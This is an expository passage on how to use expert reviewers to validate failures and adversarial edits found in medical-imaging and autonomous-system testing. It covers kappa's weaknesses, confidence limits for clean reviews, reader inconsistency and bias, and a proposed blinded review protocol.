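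Kappa can be low even when readers agree about almost everything. Ominde, Sande and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, had two readers grade the quality of 2,716 chest X-rays of Kenyan children. The readers agreed on 96 percent of the films, but kappa was only 0.15, because nearly every film was good enough to read and the readers would have agreed on almost all of them by chance. Kappa has the same problem when reviewers accept almost every test input. If one reviewer accepts every input and the other accepts 97 percent, they agree on 97 percent of the inputs, but kappa is zero.

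In a much larger example from the English breast-screening programme, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) compared two independent readers' decisions on whether to recall each of 401,682 women for more tests (*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*). The readers agreed on 93.6 percent of first screenings and 97.2 percent of later ones, when older mammograms were available for comparison. Kappa was 0.62 for both groups of screenings. Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable when one answer is rare, and favour PABAK and Gwet's AC, which depend less on rarity.

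In the example of the 100 films, those measures give 0.80 and 0.88 instead of 0.44. They are more stable, but they hide the disagreement about which films changed. In the screening counts, when one reader recalled a woman, the other did too 65 percent of the time at first screenings and 63 percent at later ones. Readers didn't get better at agreeing on whom to recall, so kappa's failure to rise was not entirely a distortion.

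A simple remedy is to report agreement separately for each answer. *Intra and interobserver reliability of the interpretation of high-resolution computed tomography* also recommends this when agreement is high but kappa is low. The two radiologists agree 94 percent of the time on "unchanged" and 50 percent of the time on "changed". The figure for "changed" matters more for knowing which attacks altered the diagnosis.

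### What a clean review proves

Suppose an expert examines 20 randomly chosen tests and judges none of them unrealistic. If a share $p$ of all the tests were unrealistic, the chance of drawing 20 realistic ones would be $(1-p)^{20}$. That chance falls to 5 percent at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14 ,$$

so at 95 percent confidence, as many as 14 percent of the tests could still be unrealistic. It takes 59 tests without a single rejection to bring the limit down to 5 percent, and 299 to bring it down to 1 percent. The BMW expert reviewed 20 tests from each group of failures, so even a perfect score for a group would have left room for about one unrealistic test in seven.

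Gurram and colleagues used this calculation in their study of erased lesions. They would accept an editing tool only if the upper limit on the share of images in which specialists still saw the finding was 10 percent or less. With 36 edited images per tool, a tool could pass only if the specialists saw the finding in none of them. (They used a slightly stricter formula, which gives a limit of 9.7 percent for zero sightings in 36 images.) The specialists saw the finding in 16 images from one tool and 17 from the other.

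The limit also assumes that the expert spots every unrealistic test. If the expert notices only 70 percent of them, the limit after 20 clean tests rises from 14 percent to 20 percent. A larger sample of tests wouldn't show whether another expert would have given the same answers.

### Would the reader have changed anyway?

Clinicians sometimes change their reading of an unaltered film. The share of readings that change after an attack therefore means little unless the same clinicians also reread some unaltered films.

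Ominde and colleagues measured this by hiding 159 duplicates among their chest X-rays. Each duplicate appeared at least four batches after the original, with about 100 films in a batch. The table compares their results with three other sets of repeat readings. The tuberculosis figures come from *Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays of children*, and the COVID-19 figure from *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*, in which one radiologist graded 1,208 films twice. For the mammograms, 21 radiologists in Catalonia read the same 100 cases twice, six months apart.

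| Task | Same reader, second time | Two different readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on children's chest X-rays | 89% and 93% | 89% |
| Chest X-rays of children exposed to tuberculosis | 84%, 95% and 96% | 90% and 93% |
| Severity grade for COVID-19 on chest X-rays | 69% | – |
| Recall after a mammogram | 84% | 77% |

Readers generally disagreed with themselves almost as often as with each other. More detailed questions also produced less consistent answers. The Catalan radiologists repeated their recall decision 84 percent of the time, but repeated their choice among six categories for the mammograms only 67 percent of the time.

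The baseline also depends on the cases. Pairs of readers in Catalonia agreed on recall far less often than pairs in England, but nearly half of the Catalan cases were cancers or earlier false alarms. At an ordinary screening, most women are clearly healthy. Researchers therefore need to have the same readers read the unaltered versions of the attacked images more than once, instead of taking a baseline from another study.

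One clinician changed the diagnosis on 26 percent of the attacked multi-disease chest X-rays described earlier. If that clinician was as inconsistent as the readers in the table were on yes-or-no questions, ordinary inconsistency would explain between a sixth and three-fifths of those changes.

A baseline helps only if the sample is large enough. Suppose a radiologist changes 10 of 100 readings on unaltered films and 15 of 100 on attacked ones. The attack seems to have changed five readings, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +14 percentage points. Researchers would need nearly 700 films of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real five-point difference. Using the same films in both conditions can reduce that number, since some films are harder to read than others.

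### What reviewers know beforehand

Expectations affect how long radiologists spend on an X-ray. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* analyses two experiments in which 22 experienced radiologists each read 30 chest X-rays. Half of the films were abnormal, but the experimenters gave the radiologists different figures, ranging from 9 to 22. The radiologists spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal film when they expected few abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected many.

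More searching doesn't necessarily produce more false alarms. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* cites an experiment in which higher expectations did not increase false alarms in diagnosis. Suspicion of tampering may be more likely to cause them, since three of the five mammogram readers in the study by Zhou and colleagues doubted many images in the session that contained no fakes. Researchers can reduce this suspicion by mentioning alterations as late as possible, as in the study that RSNA described.

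Hindsight creates a different bias, because a failure that someone has already pointed out looks more obvious than it was. In *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception* (2020), Chen, Littlefair and colleagues gave 16 radiologists 15 blurred chest X-rays, each containing one nodule. The radiologists sharpened each image until they could find the nodule, then blurred it again until the nodule disappeared. The two points differed significantly, so knowing where the nodule was changed how much blur the radiologists thought was needed to hide it.

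The researchers then explained hindsight bias and repeated the experiment, and the difference was no longer significant. The warning may have worked, but the radiologists had already found the nodules once, so if the films were the same, they had hindsight from the start of the second round. Withholding the answer is safer than warning people about its effect.

Hindsight can also change the standard by which researchers judge a model. In work by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, reviewers guided by patients' CT scans marked very faint abnormalities on the X-rays. One algorithm found 69.6 percent of the abnormalities marked this way, but 82.7 percent of those that readers could see on the X-rays alone. Similarly, a reviewer who knows where an attack erased a lesion may "see" a trace of it that no ordinary reader would find.

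Engineers who review a crash are also prone to hindsight bias. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on this bias. It also cites safety specialists who consider the bias an obstacle to judging what people could have foreseen before an accident. If engineers watch a simulated collision before they are asked whether the situation could arise, they already know how it ends. It would be better to ask them about the situation before showing the outcome, and to mix it with others that the car handled safely.

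### Familiar failures and private standards

People tend to judge an event as likely if they can easily think of examples. Ghamizi and colleagues cite evidence of this availability bias among radiologists, along with a tendency to look for evidence that confirms a diagnosis they already have in mind. An expert may therefore reject a new type of failure as unrealistic just because nobody has reported it. The Volvo practitioners' reaction is consistent with availability bias, since they took the patterned T-shirt seriously after seeing ordinary clothing confuse their own systems.

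But the pattern doesn't prove a bias, because past failures are also good evidence of future ones. The BMW specialist accepted two types of failure that earlier testing had never found. To test directly whether experts wrongly reject new failures, researchers would have to show them failures that had occurred elsewhere, without telling them that the failures were real.

There is better evidence that experts overlook what they don't expect. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a small nodule, into a scan that radiologists were searching for nodules. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed the gorilla, and most of those 20 had looked straight at it. So an expert who reports nothing odd about an image may not have checked for anything odd.

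Experts also have personal standards of realism. Wang, Manassi and colleagues (2022) asked seven radiologists to rate how real 100 CT images of lesions looked in *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images*. A GAN had made half of the images, and some appeared twice. The radiologists could barely tell real from fake ($d'$ = 0.27), but each tended to repeat their own errors. The errors in a radiologist's first and second ratings of the same images had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.22 between different radiologists.

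Asking one radiologist again would therefore mostly reproduce the same personal bias, while averaging several radiologists would cancel some of it out. If $r$ is the correlation between two raters, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of $k$ raters is

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r} .$$

With $r = 0.22$, this gives 0.46 for panels of three, 0.59 for panels of five and 0.74 for panels of ten. A single expert's rating of realism may depend more on the expert than on the image. These figures are rough because they come from only seven radiologists.

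A reviewer's employer or co-authors might also influence the verdict. All eight engineers who rated the robot-testing tool worked for the company that used it, and all eight called it effective. They may be right, but nobody asked engineers outside the company. None of the studies of machine-found failures described so far compared insiders with outsiders on the same cases, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

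Blinding can protect a study from bias even when its reviewers have a stake in it. Two of the four reviewers who read images for Gurram and colleagues are co-authors, and the researchers offer authorship to any specialist who completes the reading. But none of the reviewers knew which images had been edited. One of the co-authors, the gastroenterologist, still saw a polyp in three of the seven images from which the study's main tool had supposedly erased it, and this contributed to the study failing the researchers' own criterion.

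### Who should judge what?

Crowd workers can say whether an everyday picture is recognisable, and trained labellers can remove obviously broken images from a specialist dataset, as they did with the power-grid photographs. For harder questions, trainee doctors would be cheaper than specialists but may not be an adequate substitute. Before Gurram and colleagues recruited specialists, two trainees read a separate selection of images from the same collection. The table shows how often each reader reported a finding, and covers only erasures made with the main editing tool.

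| Reader | Lesion present | Lesion erased | Never had a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 25 of 27 | 13 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| Gastroenterologist | 8 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Radiology trainee | 26 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Internal medicine trainee | 29 of 32 | 19 of 32 | 16 of 32 |

The internal medicine trainee found nearly all the real lesions but also reported lesions in half of the images that never had any. These false reports could be detected only because the test included lesion-free images. They make the trainee's 19 reports of lesions in images where they had been erased very weak evidence that the erasures failed.

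The choice of readers affected whether the study passed one of its own tests. The researchers wanted to show that AI models still report findings in properly erased images, and required the lower end of the confidence interval for the reporting rate to exceed 20 percent. On the 10 images in which neither trainee saw a finding, the models reported one 26 percent of the time, but the interval ran from 10 to 42 percent, so the study failed the test. It passed on the 20 images that the specialists accepted, described earlier, where the lower end was 32 percent. Part of the difference comes from the larger sample, and from requiring two trainees but only one specialist to clear an image.

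Other comparisons of trainees with specialists are less clear. In *Early chest x-ray severity assessed by the MBrixia score*, two experienced radiologists agreed with each other (kappa 0.56) more than either did with a resident (0.43 and 0.45), but the difference could have been due to chance. The type of specialist may matter more than seniority for spotting fakes. In the RSNA study, experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists.

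No single profession can answer all five questions. The following division is a proposal based on these results.

| Question | Who should judge | Useful controls |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input valid? | Crowd workers for everyday images, trained labellers or trainees as a first filter for specialist ones | Unaltered and deliberately ruined images |
| Is the label preserved? | At least two specialists in that type of case | Unaltered images, some of them shown twice |
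| Is it realistic? | A panel of specialists, plus someone who knows the sensor | Real images and harmless edits |
| Could it arise? | System engineers with field records, or security staff for attacks | Failures that have occurred, and impossible ones |
| Does the error have consequences? | Clinicians for treatment, engineers for backups and safeguards | Past incidents with known outcomes |

### A sound protocol

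A study that follows this division would also need rules for choosing the cases, showing them and reporting the answers.

1. The researchers draw failures at random from everything the search found. If they pick the most striking examples, the confidence limits no longer apply.
2. They mix in the controls. Harmless edits are particularly useful because they show whether readers react to the missing lesion or to traces of the software. Of the 212 images that Gurram and colleagues showed their specialists, 72 had an erased lesion, 68 had a harmless edit, and 72 were unedited, half of them with a lesion and half without.
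3. Each reader works alone, sees one case at a time without its original, and doesn't know the model's answer. The order differs for each reader, because the previous case can influence the next verdict, as *Modeling sequential context effects in diagnostic interpretation of screening mammograms* explains.
4. Readers give the diagnosis first and judge realism afterwards. Engineers estimate how often a situation arises before they learn that the system failed in it. Questions about consequences come last, since they require knowing the error.
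5. At least three people answer each question that depends on opinion, and the researchers publish every reader's counts along with the agreement for each answer.
6. The researchers decide in advance what result would count as a pass, and who settles disagreements.

Parts of this protocol are already in use. In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018), three radiologists read 30 altered and 30 original mammograms, knowing only that a computer had modified some of them. They rated the likelihood of cancer separately from whether the image was real. Mirsky and colleagues also asked their radiologists about consequences, and the radiologists said that every patient with an inserted cancer would need follow-up treatment or a referral.

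Separate scores lose their value if researchers then average them. In *Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis*, Kaveevorayan, Pitakaso and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists rate synthetic spine X-rays from 1 to 5 on anatomy, signs of disease, technical quality and geometry. An image counted as plausible if its mean score from both radiologists was at least 4. If that mean covers all four scales, an image would pass even if both radiologists gave it a 1 for anatomy and a 5 on everything else. The reported kappa of 0.78 covers all the ratings together, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists agreed equally well on each scale.

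Recruiting several specialists is expensive, but relying on one is risky because experts can disagree widely. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, agreement scores for pairs of mammogram readers averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Some of that spread is due to chance, as one pair had read only 118 cases together, about five of which would normally lead to a recall.

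### When an expert says "this could not happen"

When a domain expert rejects a failure as impossible, the reason may be sound knowledge or a lack of imagination. Long experience can't rule out rare events, just as a year of records without a detector fault couldn't rule one out in the hospital example. Past experience is also a poor guide to what an attacker who has not yet tried might do.

For these reasons, an expert's judgment that a case could not happen should not be the only reason to dismiss it. But testers do need some way to discard failures. In the comparison of image generators by Maryam and colleagues, about two thirds of the apparent errors were not real, so investigating them all would have wasted most of a team's time. Automated validators can remove some of these, but they can't judge whether a flight plan or a traffic situation is possible.

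Both arguments are right, and how to balance them depends on how often the expert is wrong. Suppose a search finds 100 failures, 30 of which could really occur. The expert wrongly rejects 3 of those 30 and correctly rejects 56 of the other 70. Closing all 59 rejected cases avoids 56 pointless investigations but misses three real faults. That is acceptable if the faults only make a voice assistant ask needless questions, but not if they cause collisions.

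The expert's reason for rejecting a case matters more than the expert's confidence. If the reason is "The software refuses two identical waypoints," an engineer can check it in minutes and close the case if it is true. "I have never seen that" is only a reason to give the case lower priority. Testers can also investigate a random sample of the rejected cases. In this example, a sample of 20 would have a 72 percent chance of including at least one of the three real faults, and finding one would be a reason to reopen the rest.
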